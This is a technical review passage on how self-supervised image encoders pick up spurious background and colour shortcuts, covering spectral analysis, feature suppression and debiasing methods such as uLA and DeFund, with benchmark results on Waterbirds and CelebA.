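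Hamidieh and colleagues call the strength of such a link the connectivity of two groups. For groups G<sub>1</sub> and G<sub>2</sub> it is

$$w(G_1,G_2)=\frac{1}{|G_1|\,|G_2|}\sum_{x\in G_1,\;x'\in G_2} w_{xx'}$$

where w<sub>xx'</sub> is the probability that augmentation produces x and x' as two views of the same original image. They assume that augmentations blur the class more often than the shortcut. Groups with the same background then have stronger links than groups with the same kind of bird.

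### The four-group calculation

A small model shows what follows from this assumption. It has four equally large groups and four weights: g for two views in the same group, s for groups that share only the shortcut, c for groups that share only the class, and n for groups that share neither. With the groups in the order landbird on land, landbird on water, waterbird on land and waterbird on water, the weights form the matrix

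$$A=\begin{bmatrix} g & c & s & n\\ c & g & n & s\\ s & n & g & c\\ n & s & c & g\end{bmatrix}.$$

An eigenvector of A is a pattern of values over the groups that multiplication by A only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvector for the background is (1, −1, 1, −1), with 1 for the land groups and −1 for the water groups. Multiplying the first row of A by this vector gives g − c + s − n, and the other rows give the same number with alternating signs, so this number is the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues for the other patterns can be calculated in the same way.

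| Pattern over the groups | Vector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| All groups alike | (1, 1, 1, 1) | g + s + c + n |
| Background (shortcut) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | g + s − c − n |
| Kind of bird (class) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | g + c − s − n |
| Bias-aligned or bias-conflicting | (1, −1, −1, 1) | g + n − s − c |

The shortcut's eigenvalue minus the class's eigenvalue is 2(s − c), so the background is the stronger pattern whenever augmentations link groups that share a background more strongly than groups that share a bird class.

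To connect the matrix to an encoder, Hamidieh and colleagues use the spectral contrastive loss, a variant of the contrastive loss that is easier to analyse. An encoder that minimises it places the groups so that the inner products of their features match the matrix as closely as possible. Each pattern gets its own coordinate, with a size proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue:

$$b=\sqrt{g+s-c-n}\ \text{ for the shortcut},\qquad a=\sqrt{g+c-s-n}\ \text{ for the class}.$$

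If s is larger than c, the groups are further apart by background than by bird. The paper states this result with the comparison reversed, apparently because two of its symbols swap meanings between the definition of connectivity and the small model. Its conclusion that the classifier will favour the shortcut is consistent with the comparison as given here.

The labelled data also affect whether a classifier does so. If they contain only bias-aligned examples, with landbirds on land at (a, b) and waterbirds on water at (−a, −b), the linear classifier with the widest margin has the weights (a, b). It gives a landbird on water, at (a, −b), a score of a² − b². If b is larger than a, the score is negative, and the classifier classifies the bird as a waterbird. If all four groups appear in equal numbers, the background coordinate doesn't help separate the classes, and the classifier would use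 only the class coordinate, however small it is.

The four-group model alone therefore does not predict failure in Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments, where the classifier was trained on balanced data. Such a classifier fails only if the class information in the features is also weak, noisy or missing.

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, show how it can go missing. They analyse an idealised view-matching objective that requires the features to be uncorrelated and to have equal variance. For a function f of a view, let

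$$(Tf)(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X^{(2)})\mid X^{(1)}=x\right]$$

be the average value of f on a second view when the first view is x. The eigenvectors of T are patterns, and a high eigenvalue means that the pattern is stable from one view to the next. Luthra and colleagues prove that an encoder with k features keeps exactly the k most stable patterns, as long as there is a gap in stability after the last one it keeps. A task survives to the extent that its label lies in those patterns.

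In the four-group model, an encoder with room for only one feature would encode the background rather than the bird if s is larger than c. No amount of balanced labelled data could then recover the class. An encoder with room for two features would keep both if c is larger than n, because the class is then the next most stable pattern. Real encoders have hundreds of features or more, but photographs also contain many stable patterns that this model leaves out, such as lighting, colour and the position of the horizon.

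### The measured rates

Hamidieh and colleagues tested their assumption on four of the datasets. For each pair of groups, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP features to tell the groups' augmented images apart. They used its error rate as a stand-in for the probability that augmentation turns an example of one group into an example of the other. The last column of the table shows the difference 2(s − c), calculated from their rates.

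| Dataset | Same shortcut, different class (s) | Same class, different shortcut (c) | Neither shared (n) | Shortcut eigenvalue minus class eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 13.4 |
| Coloured digits | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% | 46.6 |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% | 5.4 |
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 28.2 |

On all four datasets, the classifiers confused groups with the same shortcut more often than groups with the same class. For Waterbirds, the shortcut's eigenvalue is g + 25.3 − 11.2 − 7.8, or g + 6.3, and the class's is g + 11.2 − 25.3 − 7.8, or g − 21.9. The paper doesn't report g, but a classifier trained to separate two random halves of one group would be wrong about half the time, so 50 is a reasonable stand-in. With g = 50, the eigenvalues are 56.3 and 28.1, which makes the background coordinate about 1.4 times as large as the bird coordinate.

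These rates support the assumption, but they don't measure the effect of augmentation alone. CLIP's features may separate sea from forest more easily than gulls from sparrows even in unaltered photographs. The classifiers would then make more errors between groups that share a background. On MetaShift, where the rates are 16.3% and 13.6%, a small effect like this could explain the whole difference.

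### Feature suppression

A shortcut can also keep an encoder from learning other features, an effect called feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) demonstrated it in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* by pretraining a network with SimCLR on images that each contained two handwritten digits. They kept one digit at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the other, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify each digit from the network's features.

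When both digits were small, accuracy was 98.7%. When the second digit measured 80 by 80, accuracy on it was 99.4%, but accuracy on the small digit fell to 20.3%, little better than an untrained network's 16.5%. A network trained with labels still reached 99.0% on the small digit. Lowering SimCLR's temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised accuracy on the small digit only to 39.9%.

They found the same trade-off when they overlaid handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs. As the number of different digit images in the training set grew, SimCLR's features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. The accuracy of a network trained with ImageNet's labels hardly changed.

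The contrastive loss explains much of this, because any cue that reliably identifies the matching view brings the loss close to zero. When Chen, Luo and Li added channels with a few random bits to each image and kept the bits identical in both views, SimCLR failed to learn useful features of the picture. Ten bits are enough to label 1,024 images, and each further bit doubles that number, so a few more bits keep the task easy even with a much larger batch. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) gives a more visible example, in which each CIFAR-10 image has a different watermark in the corner. SimCLR's loss fell quickly to zero once the encoder had learned the watermark, but much more slowly on images without one.

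Random bits and individual watermarks don't predict the class, so they aren't dataset bias. They do harm by letting the model solve the pretraining task without learning about the class. A background that correlates with the class can do the same, and it can also mislead the classifier afterwards.

Other objectives may be less vulnerable to suppression. The extra bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and learns to reconstruct it. Removing the negatives doesn't seem to help, since suppression also appeared in a preliminary test of BYOL, which doesn't use them. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic and that they mostly studied methods with negatives. Their results show that suppression can be almost complete, but they don't establish how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

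Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that better optimisation does not prevent encoders from suppressing features. They call a feature suppressed if the encoder's outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. For an idealised dataset with independent, evenly distributed features and unlimited negatives, they proved that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it suppresses a given feature or distinguishes all its values.

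Lower loss sometimes meant worse features in practice too. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture, probably because colour made views easy to match. Making the matching task harder, with a lower temperature or more similar negatives, improved the representation of shape and texture but harmed that of colour. A harder task could therefore improve the class features if the shortcut is easier to learn than the class, but someone has to know which features the later task needs.

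### Balancing groups during pretraining

Sampling the groups equally works well in supervised training, but Hamidieh and colleagues found that resampling during self-supervised pretraining did not consistently improve the features. The size of the effect for the coloured digits is unclear, because they list a baseline of 75.4% in their table but calculate the differences from 80.7%.

The four-group model offers an explanation, because the background can dominate even when its groups are equal. Resampling changes how often the encoder processes a waterbird on land, but not how cropping or colour changes alter the image. It also adds no new birds. Waterbirds has 56 training images of waterbirds on land and 3,498 of landbirds on land, so sampling the two groups equally would repeat each of the 56 about 62 times as often as an average image from the larger group.

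A self-supervised encoder could handle imbalanced class sizes well and still arrange its features by background. Hamidieh and colleagues cite 2021 work by Liu and others that found self-supervised encoders more robust to dataset imbalance, but class imbalance is a different problem from a shortcut. A dataset with few waterbirds gives the encoder fewer chances to learn what they look like, whereas a shortcut gives it an easier way to match views of the birds it has.

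How researchers fill each batch may matter more than how often each group appears overall. The background helps rule out half the negatives in a batch split equally between land and water backgrounds, but none if every image in the batch has water behind the bird. Robinson and colleagues proved for their idealised dataset that an encoder trained on batches whose images all share certain features will suppress those features. Building such batches requires labels for the shortcut, which unlabelled datasets usually lack, and training on them would make the encoder less useful for any later task that needs the background.

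In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed a resampling method that needs no labels. They pretrained SimCLR on a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually has its own type of image corruption. The features of two augmented views of the same image became similar faster for bias-aligned images than for bias-conflicting ones. Nam and colleagues had observed the same order of learning in networks trained with labels.

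Zhu and colleagues use this difference to choose which images to sample more often. They keep a running average s<sub>i</sub> of the similarity between two views of image i and give the image the sampling weight

$$h(s_i)=\max\left(0,\; s^*-\gamma\,(s_i-s^*)\right)$$

where s* is a threshold near the low end of the similarities and γ is a constant, usually above 1. Images that the encoder learns slowly get more weight, and those it already matches very well may get none. The table shows accuracy on test images without the correlation, where guessing would score 10%. Barlow Twins is another view-matching method, which avoids collapse by discouraging features from duplicating one another.

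| Objective | 95% bias-aligned, ordinary sampling | 95%, speed-based sampling | 99.5% bias-aligned, ordinary sampling | 99.5%, speed-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 21.2% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 14.7% |
| SimCLR | 44.1% | 48.0% | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 47.8% | 51.5% | 22.1% | 25.1% |
| DINO | 52.8% | 54.7% | 30.3% | 32.9% |

Speed-based sampling helped every method, but only by one to four percentage points. The choice of objective mattered much more, with DINO the strongest and SimSiam far behind. Hamidieh and colleagues used SimSiam in most of their experiments, so their results may make self-supervised pretraining look worse than it would with DINO. The table has no scores for encoders pretrained on unbiased images, so it doesn't show how much of SimSiam's weakness comes from the shortcut.

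Zhu and colleagues also trained the linear classifier on the biased data, so these accuracies reflect both the encoder's bias and whatever the classifier learned from biased labels. The singular values of the encoder's features, which measure how much the features vary along each direction, give more direct evidence about the encoder. With 99.5% bias-aligned images, most of the singular values fell off faster than with 95%, so a few directions dominated. A linear classifier learns fastest along the dominant directions, and Zhu and colleagues argue that these contain the shortcut. The strength of the correlation therefore does affect the features, even though removing the correlation doesn't guarantee good ones.

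The gains were also small on ordinary datasets. On CelebA, the classifier correctly identified 38.9% of blond men as blond, up from 37.2%. On chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, it correctly identified 34.8% of healthy older patients as healthy, up from 31.6%. The method can also work with masked autoencoders if it measures the similarity between two differently masked versions of an image. On CelebA, this version also sampled blond men more often and improved the results for them.

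### Changing the views or their features

If the augmentations cause the problem, changing them addresses it more directly than resampling does. SimCLR's colour distortion already removes a shortcut based on colour, and other augmentations can remove traces of the camera. But designers need to know what the shortcut is to choose an augmentation that removes it.

Hamidieh and colleagues propose LateTVG for this situation, a method that alters the encoder instead of the image. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Spurious Correlations*, an earlier workshop abstract by Hamidieh, Zhang and Ghassemi, reports that shortcut information is concentrated in the encoder's later layers. LateTVG prunes those layers during pretraining by setting some of their weights to zero. The same image then produces a different feature vector, which the encoder is trained to match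 as a new view. If pruning disturbs the encoding of the background more than that of the bird, the new views should strengthen the links between groups of the same class, as replacing the background in the image would. Hamidieh and colleagues found lower connectivity through the shortcut in encoders trained this way, which fits this explanation.

LateTVG needs no group labels or class labels during pretraining, and the paper reports better worst-group performance on four datasets. The size of the gains is uncertain. On three datasets, the best worst-group accuracy listed for LateTVG is higher than its average accuracy. A single model's average accuracy on a test set can't be lower than its accuracy on the worst group, so the two figures must come from different runs or settings. The number of datasets with gains also changed between versions of the work, from five in the first workshop abstract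 to three in a later abstract with the same title.

A further problem is that the Waterbirds baseline performed at about the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The classifier on ordinary SimSiam features had an average accuracy of 50.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 48.3%. A classifier that relied on the background would do well on two groups and badly on the other two. This one did badly on average, so its encoder seems to have learned little that a linear classifier could use to recognise the birds. The background could have suppressed the bird features, but the dataset could also have been too small. Zhu and colleagues left Waterbirds out of their experiments because self-supervised pretraining needs more data.

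Robinson and colleagues also change the features instead of the image. At each step, their method moves the matching view's features slightly away from the original's and moves the negatives' features towards the original's. These changes increase the loss the most, so they weaken whichever cue the encoder currently uses to find the match. Training on the average of the ordinary loss and this harder one encourages the encoder to use additional cues without giving up the first. Robinson and colleagues report less suppression and better results on vision and medical imaging tasks. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) pursues the same aim by training in stages, each of which adds features while preserving those from earlier stages.

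When researchers do know the shortcut, image generators now let them replace it. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) cuts the bird out of each Waterbirds training image and uses a diffusion model to generate four new backgrounds: an ocean, a lake, mountains and a forest. It then trains an encoder with a contrastive loss in which matching views show the same bird against different backgrounds. In the four-group model, this raises c and lowers s.

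After further training with group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 92.5%. Without the contrastive stage, group DRO on the same generated images reached 89.6%. Matching the views therefore seems to help beyond adding images, although the comparison also removed ten epochs of training. Using lower learning rates for the encoder's earlier layers during fine-tuning mattered more. Without them, accuracy fell to 85.8%, which suggests that fine-tuning can overwrite good features as well as bad ones.

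These results do not show that self-supervised pretraining from scratch can avoid background bias. Yadav and colleagues started from an encoder pretrained with ImageNet's labels, used group labels in the final training, and chose prompts that matched the known shortcut. Their comparison lists last-layer retraining, which needs no generated images, at 92.3%, within the run-to-run variation of their own result.

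## Debiasing methods that start from a biased self-supervised encoder

An encoder that has picked up a shortcut can also help researchers find it. A classifier trained on its features tends to classify bias-aligned images correctly and bias-conflicting ones incorrectly. Researchers can therefore use its mistakes to find images that break the correlation, even if nobody has labelled the shortcut.

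Two methods debias models using encoders pretrained on the biased images. uLA (unsupervised logit adjustment), by Tsirigotis and colleagues, uses a classifier's predictions to correct the loss of a second network. *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2022) presents DeFund, which deliberately makes one encoder more biased and gives extra weight to the images that a classifier on its features gets wrong.

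Both methods greatly improved accuracy on bias-conflicting images in some tests, so debiasing can work even when it starts from a biased encoder. But neither study applies the same debiasing to both a biased and an unbiased self-supervised encoder, so we can't tell from their results how much bias the final model inherits from the encoder.

### A stand-in for the shortcut

uLA starts by pretraining an encoder on the training images, without labels, using MoCo v2+, an updated version of MoCo. It then freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier, or "head", to predict the class from the biased labelled data. The head's predictions stand in for the unknown shortcut. If the head classifies a picture as a landbird, the picture probably has a land background.

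A linear head's errors can help identify bias-conflicting images because it can't easily memorise exceptions. For a classifier that relies on backgrounds, a waterbird on land is like a mislabelled image. A large network can memorise that image's label, so its errors may miss many such images. When Park and colleagues trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds, its training errors included only 11.7% of the bias-conflicting images.

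The stand-in also requires features that contain the shortcut. Tsirigotis and colleagues checked that their augmentations had not removed it. For the coloured digits, they used only cropping and blurring. They then trained linear classifiers on the features to predict the class and the shortcut. The table shows accuracy on images distributed like the training set and on test images where every combination of class and shortcut counts equally. MPI3D contains photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object, with shape as the class and colour as the shortcut.

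| Dataset | Class, like training set | Class, balanced test | Shortcut, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 1% bias-conflicting | 98.9% | 27.0% | 96.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% bias-conflicting | 98.9% | 36.5% | 82.1% |
| MPI3D, three colours per shape | 98.2% | 66.1% | 87.2% |
| CelebA | 94.0% | 75.4% | 90.6% |

The shortcut is easy to predict from the features on all four datasets. The large drops in class accuracy on the coloured digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 suggest that the head relied on the shortcut. These drops don't show that the features lack class information, because the head learned from biased labels.

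### How logit adjustment works

A logit is the score a network gives a class before the scores become probabilities. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* changes these scores according to how common each class is, so that a classifier doesn't neglect rare classes. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) applies this idea to shortcuts. Its method, LC, trains a biased and a debiased network together, whereas uLA finishes training the biased classifier first and then keeps it fixed.

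uLA next compares the true labels with the head's predictions. For a training set D, it estimates how often a true label y occurs with a biased prediction y<sub>b</sub>:

$$\hat p(y,y_b)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x',y')\in D}p_b(y_b\mid x')\,\mathbf{1}(y=y')$$

Here p<sub>b</sub>(y<sub>b</sub> | x') is the probability the head assigns to class y<sub>b</sub>, and the indicator is 1 if the true label is y and 0 otherwise. A temperature τ controls how concentrated the head's probabilities are. If the head assigned probability 1 to a single class for every image, the result would be a table of counts, as in this invented example with 1,000 training images.

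| True label | Head predicts landbird | Head predicts waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 760 | 20 |
| Waterbird | 40 | 180 |

Of the 800 images that the head classifies as landbirds, 95% are landbirds and 5% are waterbirds. uLA uses these conditional probabilities, p̂(y | y<sub>b</sub>), to adjust the logits.

The debiased network starts from the same MoCo weights as the biased classifier, with a new, random final layer, and fine-tuning changes all its weights. If h(x)<sub>y</sub> is its logit for class y and ŷ<sub>b</sub> is the head's prediction for the image, the loss is

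$$\ell(x,y)=-\log\frac{\exp\left(h(x)_y+\eta\log\hat p(y\mid\hat y_b)\right)}{\sum_k\exp\left(h(x)_k+\eta\log\hat p(k\mid\hat y_b)\right)}$$

where η sets the strength of the adjustment. With η = 0, this is ordinary training.

If η is 1 and the head predicts "landbird", the adjustment adds log 0.95, or −0.05, to the landbird logit and log 0.05, or −3.00, to the waterbird logit. The network's own waterbird logit must therefore exceed its landbird logit by 2.94 to reach even odds. The tuned value for Waterbirds was η = 3, which would raise this margin to 8.83.

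If the network's own logits start out equal, it gives each class a probability of 50% without the adjustment. Each of the 760 landbird images pushes the landbird logit up by 0.5, and each of the 40 waterbird images pushes it down by 0.5, for a net upward push of 360. Most of these images have land backgrounds, so the network learns to associate land with landbirds. With the adjustment, the landbird probability starts at 95%. Each landbird image pushes the logit up by 0.05 and each waterbird image pushes it down by 0.95, so the totals are both 38 and cancel out. A feature that all 800 images share gets no net push, and the network can reduce the loss only by learning what distinguishes the 40 waterbirds from the landbirds. At test time, uLA drops the adjustment and uses the network's own logits.

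Tsirigotis and colleagues prove a guarantee for the version that uses true shortcut labels instead of the head's predictions. If the network can represent the true relation between images and labels in the training data, minimising the loss maximises a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy, the average of the per-group accuracies. The guarantee applies to uLA only to the extent that the head's predictions match the shortcut.

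### Choosing a model without group labels

Debiasing methods also need a way to choose a learning rate, a stopping point and other settings. Ordinary validation accuracy can hide reliance on a shortcut, so many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose these settings. *Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) calls this unrealistic for real-world deployment.

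uLA reuses the biased head to divide the validation images into cells. S<sub>y,y<sub>b</sub></sub> contains the images whose true label is y and whose biased prediction is y<sub>b</sub>. For a model f and K classes, the validation score is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{BalAcc}}(f)=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,y_b}\frac{1}{|S_{y,y_b}|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S_{y,y_b}}\mathbf{1}\left(y_i=\hat y(x_i;f)\right)$$

which is the average of the accuracies in the cells. If the invented table described a validation set, a model that made the same predictions as the biased head would have 94% ordinary accuracy. Its score would be only 50%, because it would get everything right in two cells and everything wrong in the other two. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Tsirigotis and colleagues used the accuracy in the worst cell instead of the average.

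The score works only if the head makes informative mistakes. If the head gets almost everything right, nearly all images fall into cells where prediction and label agree, and the score adds little to ordinary accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues found this risk in biased networks trained entirely with labels, since these can fit the whole training set.

On corrupted CIFAR-10, the correlation between validation score and group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 (95% CI 0.72 to 0.89) with a self-supervised encoder and linear head, and 0.69 (95% CI 0.59 to 0.77) with a network trained only with labels. The intervals overlap slightly, so this is moderate evidence that self-supervised pretraining makes model selection more reliable.

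### Results on the benchmarks

uLA's largest gain on corrupted CIFAR-10 came when 1% of the training images were bias-conflicting. Group-balanced accuracy was 62.5%, against 25.8% for ordinary training and 38.3% for group DRO, which had group labels. With only 0.5% bias-conflicting images, uLA reached 34.4%, about the same as LC at 34.6%. Tsirigotis and colleagues describe uLA as competitive with earlier methods on the coloured digits, where LC reached 82.3% with 1% bias-conflicting images. LC used group labels to choose its settings in both cases.

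The next table shows worst-group accuracy on the two best-known benchmarks. MaskTune hides the parts of an image that a trained model relied on, then trains the model again.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| LC | Validation | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| uLA | None | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4% | 78.0% |
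| Ordinary training | None | 72.6% | 47.2% |

uLA came close to the methods with group labels on CelebA, although its result varied by 3.7 points (one standard deviation) between runs. An earlier method that needed no group labels, from Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang, in *Boosting worst-group accuracy without group annotations*, reached 78.5% on Waterbirds and 78.9% on CelebA in the same comparison.

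The Waterbirds result provides little evidence about self-supervised pretraining because Tsirigotis and colleagues did not run MoCo on the Waterbirds images. They started from an existing ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to match earlier studies.

MPI3D poses a different problem because some combinations of shape and colour are missing from the training data. It has six shapes and six colours. In training, each shape appears in only two to five colours, but the test set contains all 36 combinations equally often. Reweighting can't correct this because the missing combinations have no examples to reweight.

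| Colours per shape | Combinations seen | Ordinary training | Group DRO | LC | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.3% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 61.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 94.6% | 98.1% |

Most of the other methods' scores are close to the share of combinations seen in training, which is what a model would score if it recognised all of those combinations and no new ones. uLA did much better at every level, and the only other score clearly above that share was LC's with five colours.

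The linear classifier on MoCo's features was right for 98.2% of images like those in training, which suggests that uLA's gains on MPI3D didn't come from identifying the colour. With three colours per shape, each colour also appears with three shapes, so a classifier that used only colour would be right about a third of the time. The linear classifier must therefore have used shape as well. Tsirigotis and colleagues also found that uLA did much worse on this dataset than the version with true shortcut labels. They attribute uLA's improvement over the other methods to self-supervised pretraining.

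### What the initial weights contribute

Tsirigotis and colleagues compared networks that started from MoCo's weights with networks that started from random weights. They trained both on corrupted CIFAR-10, MPI3D and CelebA, using ordinary training, uLA, and logit adjustment with true shortcut labels, and they used group labels to choose settings. Starting from MoCo's weights gave better results on all three datasets with all three kinds of training.

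On CelebA and corrupted CIFAR-10, however, the pretrained weights made little difference under ordinary fine-tuning. They helped much more when logit adjustment discouraged the network from using the shortcut. Pretraining on the biased images had therefore produced useful class features that ordinary fine-tuning on biased labels did not fully use.

The runs with true shortcut labels are the best evidence about initialisation, because the encoder plays no part in finding the shortcut. They show that the useful features in MoCo's weights helped more than any bias in them hurt, but the weights may still have passed on some bias. Random weights contain neither learned class features nor learned shortcut features, so comparing them with MoCo's weights can't separate the benefit of the class features from any harm done by the shortcut features. Testing whether the weights passed on bias would require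 a second MoCo encoder, pretrained on the same kinds of images but with the shortcut assigned at random, and the same logit adjustment for both encoders.

Comparing pretraining algorithms doesn't settle the question either. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting images, uLA reached 62.5% accuracy with MoCo v2+, 59.7% with BYOL and 50.1% with Barlow Twins. Tsirigotis and colleagues suggest that Barlow Twins did worse because it removes correlations between features in the training data, which may differ from those in the test data. But each algorithm supplied both the biased head's features and the debiased network's initial weights, so either could explain the difference in accuracy.

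The results for pretraining length have a similar problem. uLA's validation score selected the longest pretraining available for the three artificial datasets (500 epochs for corrupted CIFAR-10 and 100 for the others) but the shortest for CelebA (10 epochs). Longer pretraining on faces may have strengthened unwanted features. However, the search always trained the encoder and the head for the same number of epochs, so a longer-trained head might instead have made fewer of the mistakes that uLA relies on.

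### Making an encoder more biased

DeFund also trains a biased encoder to find bias-conflicting images, but keeps it separate from the encoder used for the final model. Park and colleagues base the method on how many directions a network's features vary in. They measure this by effective rank:

$$\rho(Z)=-\sum_i\bar\sigma_i\log\bar\sigma_i,\qquad \bar\sigma_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k\sigma_k}$$

where Z is the matrix of features for a batch of images and the σ<sub>i</sub> are its singular values. Effective rank is high when the features vary about equally in many directions and low when a few directions dominate. In classifiers trained on coloured digits, it fell as the correlation between digit and colour became stronger.

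They then asked whether lowering the rank would make a network more biased. Let C<sub>ij</sub> be the correlation between features i and j across a batch. The regulariser is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{reg}}=-\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2$$

and DeFund adds λ<sub>reg</sub>ℓ<sub>reg</sub> to the pretraining loss. Minimising this term makes the features more strongly correlated. If every feature were perfectly correlated with every other, the whole vector would contain only one number's worth of information. An encoder with so little room tends to keep the cue that is easiest to learn, much as an encoder with one feature keeps only the background in the four-group model.

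Park and colleagues illustrated this by using a decoder to reconstruct coloured digits from the features. Without the regulariser, the decoder recovered both digit and colour. With it, the decoder produced blurred digits and reconstructed bias-conflicting images as the digit that usually had their colour.

DeFund has two stages. In the first, it pretrains two encoders on the same unlabelled images, one with SimCLR's loss plus the regulariser and the other with SimCLR's loss alone. In the second, it trains a linear classifier on the frozen biased encoder and collects the images that the classifier gets wrong in a set E. It then trains a classifier on the main encoder with the loss

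$$\ell_{\mathrm{debias}}=\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus E}\ell(x,y)$$

so that each image in E counts λ<sub>up</sub> times as much as any other. The main encoder can stay frozen, or fine-tuning can update it too.

The main tests used CelebA and UTKFace, a set of face photographs labeled by age, gender and race. The table shows accuracy on bias-conflicting images for methods with frozen SimCLR encoders and for two methods that trained the whole network with labels. "Own errors" means that Park and colleagues gave extra weight to the images a classifier on the main encoder got wrong, without using a second encoder.

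| Task (shortcut) | SimCLR | SimCLR, own errors | DeFund | Ordinary labelled training | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, gender (age) | 36.4% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| UTKFace, race (gender) | 56.3% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.7% | 71.2% |
| CelebA, heavy makeup (gender) | 46.9% | 50.1% | 58.4% | 54.2% | 62.4% |

DeFund improved on ordinary SimCLR by 7 to 23 percentage points. For gender on UTKFace, about 17 of the 23 points came from using the main encoder's own errors. On the other two tasks, the extra biased encoder provided more than two-thirds of the gain.

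The biased encoder helped mainly by finding more of the bias-conflicting images. On the gender task, its errors included 75.9% of them, compared with 44.6% for ordinary SimCLR. It was less precise on the race task, where only 30.0% of the images it selected were bias-conflicting. DeFund still improved accuracy there, so it can work even when many of the selected images are wrong.

These gains may be somewhat overstated because Park and colleagues chose the reported models by their accuracy on bias-conflicting test images. DeFund doesn't need shortcut labels for training, but these results don't show that someone without such labels could choose equally good settings.

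DeFund also worked when only 10% of the CelebA training images had class labels. With the whole main encoder fine-tuned, it reached 60.5% accuracy on bias-conflicting images for heavy makeup, compared with 50.5% for SimCLR and 51.5% for ordinary labelled training. Unlabelled images can therefore help debiasing even when they come from the same biased dataset.

### Separating encoder bias from label bias

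Park and colleagues argue that a good encoder can still produce a biased classifier if the labelled data are biased. To test this, they pretrained SimCLR on digits with random colours, so the encoder could not learn to associate digit with colour. They trained linear classifiers on the frozen features. When 99.5% of the labelled digits were bias-aligned, accuracy was 99.8% on bias-aligned test images and 70.0% on bias-conflicting ones. When the labelled digits were unbiased, accuracy was about 96% on both.

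The encoder was the same in both cases, so the labelled data caused the 30-point gap. A poor score from a linear classifier trained on biased labels is therefore weak evidence of a biased encoder. The experiment does not test the opposite case, an unbiased classifier on an encoder pretrained on biased digits.

A further test on UTKFace comes closer to measuring how much the frozen encoder limits accuracy. For the gender task, the researchers used the true shortcut labels to give extra weight to all bias-conflicting training images. Accuracy on bias-conflicting test images was 62.0%, only 2.5 points above DeFund, although average accuracy across the groups was 78.9%, compared with 70.6% for DeFund.

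Finding every bias-conflicting image therefore didn't solve the problem. The frozen features may have represented gender poorly in the two small groups, but the classifier also had few examples of these groups to learn from, with 822 boys and only 134 adult women in the training set. The result is compatible with bias carried over from pretraining, but doesn't demonstrate it. The encoders also started from publicly available pretrained weights, so their features didn't come only from the biased faces.

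The same task shows that an encoder's accuracy before debiasing can be a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. On bias-conflicting images, ordinary linear classifiers reached 28.2% with SimSiam, 32.3% with VICReg (another method that matches views without negatives) and 36.4% with SimCLR. After DeFund, SimSiam moved from last to first with 60.4%, slightly above SimCLR's 59.5% and well above VICReg's 53.9%.

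Park and colleagues also tried the opposite of the regulariser, explicitly reducing the correlations between SimCLR's features, but the features did not become unbiased. So although low effective rank can help produce a biased encoder, raising the rank does not reliably debias one.

### When the errors don't reveal the shortcut

DeFund and uLA both need a classifier that errs mostly on bias-conflicting images. If pretraining removes the shortcut from the features, the classifier may instead fail on blurred, unusual or mislabeled images. DeFund would then give extra weight to those images, and uLA's adjustment would correct for the wrong pattern.

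Park and colleagues left coloured digits, corrupted CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds out of their main self-supervised experiments because they found SimCLR already invariant to the shortcuts. Other results make this finding hard to interpret. Their own classifier on digit features relied on colour when its labels were biased, and Tsirigotis and colleagues could identify the type of corruption in CIFAR-10 from MoCo's features with 82% accuracy. The studies used different encoders and settings, and a classifier can ignore information that its features contain. Still, practitioners should test the encoder they plan to use for any shortcuts they can anticipate.

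The methods can also fail if the encoder represents the class so well that the classifier labels bias-conflicting images correctly. DeFund then has few images to upweight. In uLA, the adjustment alone gives most training images a high probability of the correct label, so the debiased network has little to learn. The MPI3D head came close to this. uLA still did well on MPI3D, but probably because the pretrained features were good.

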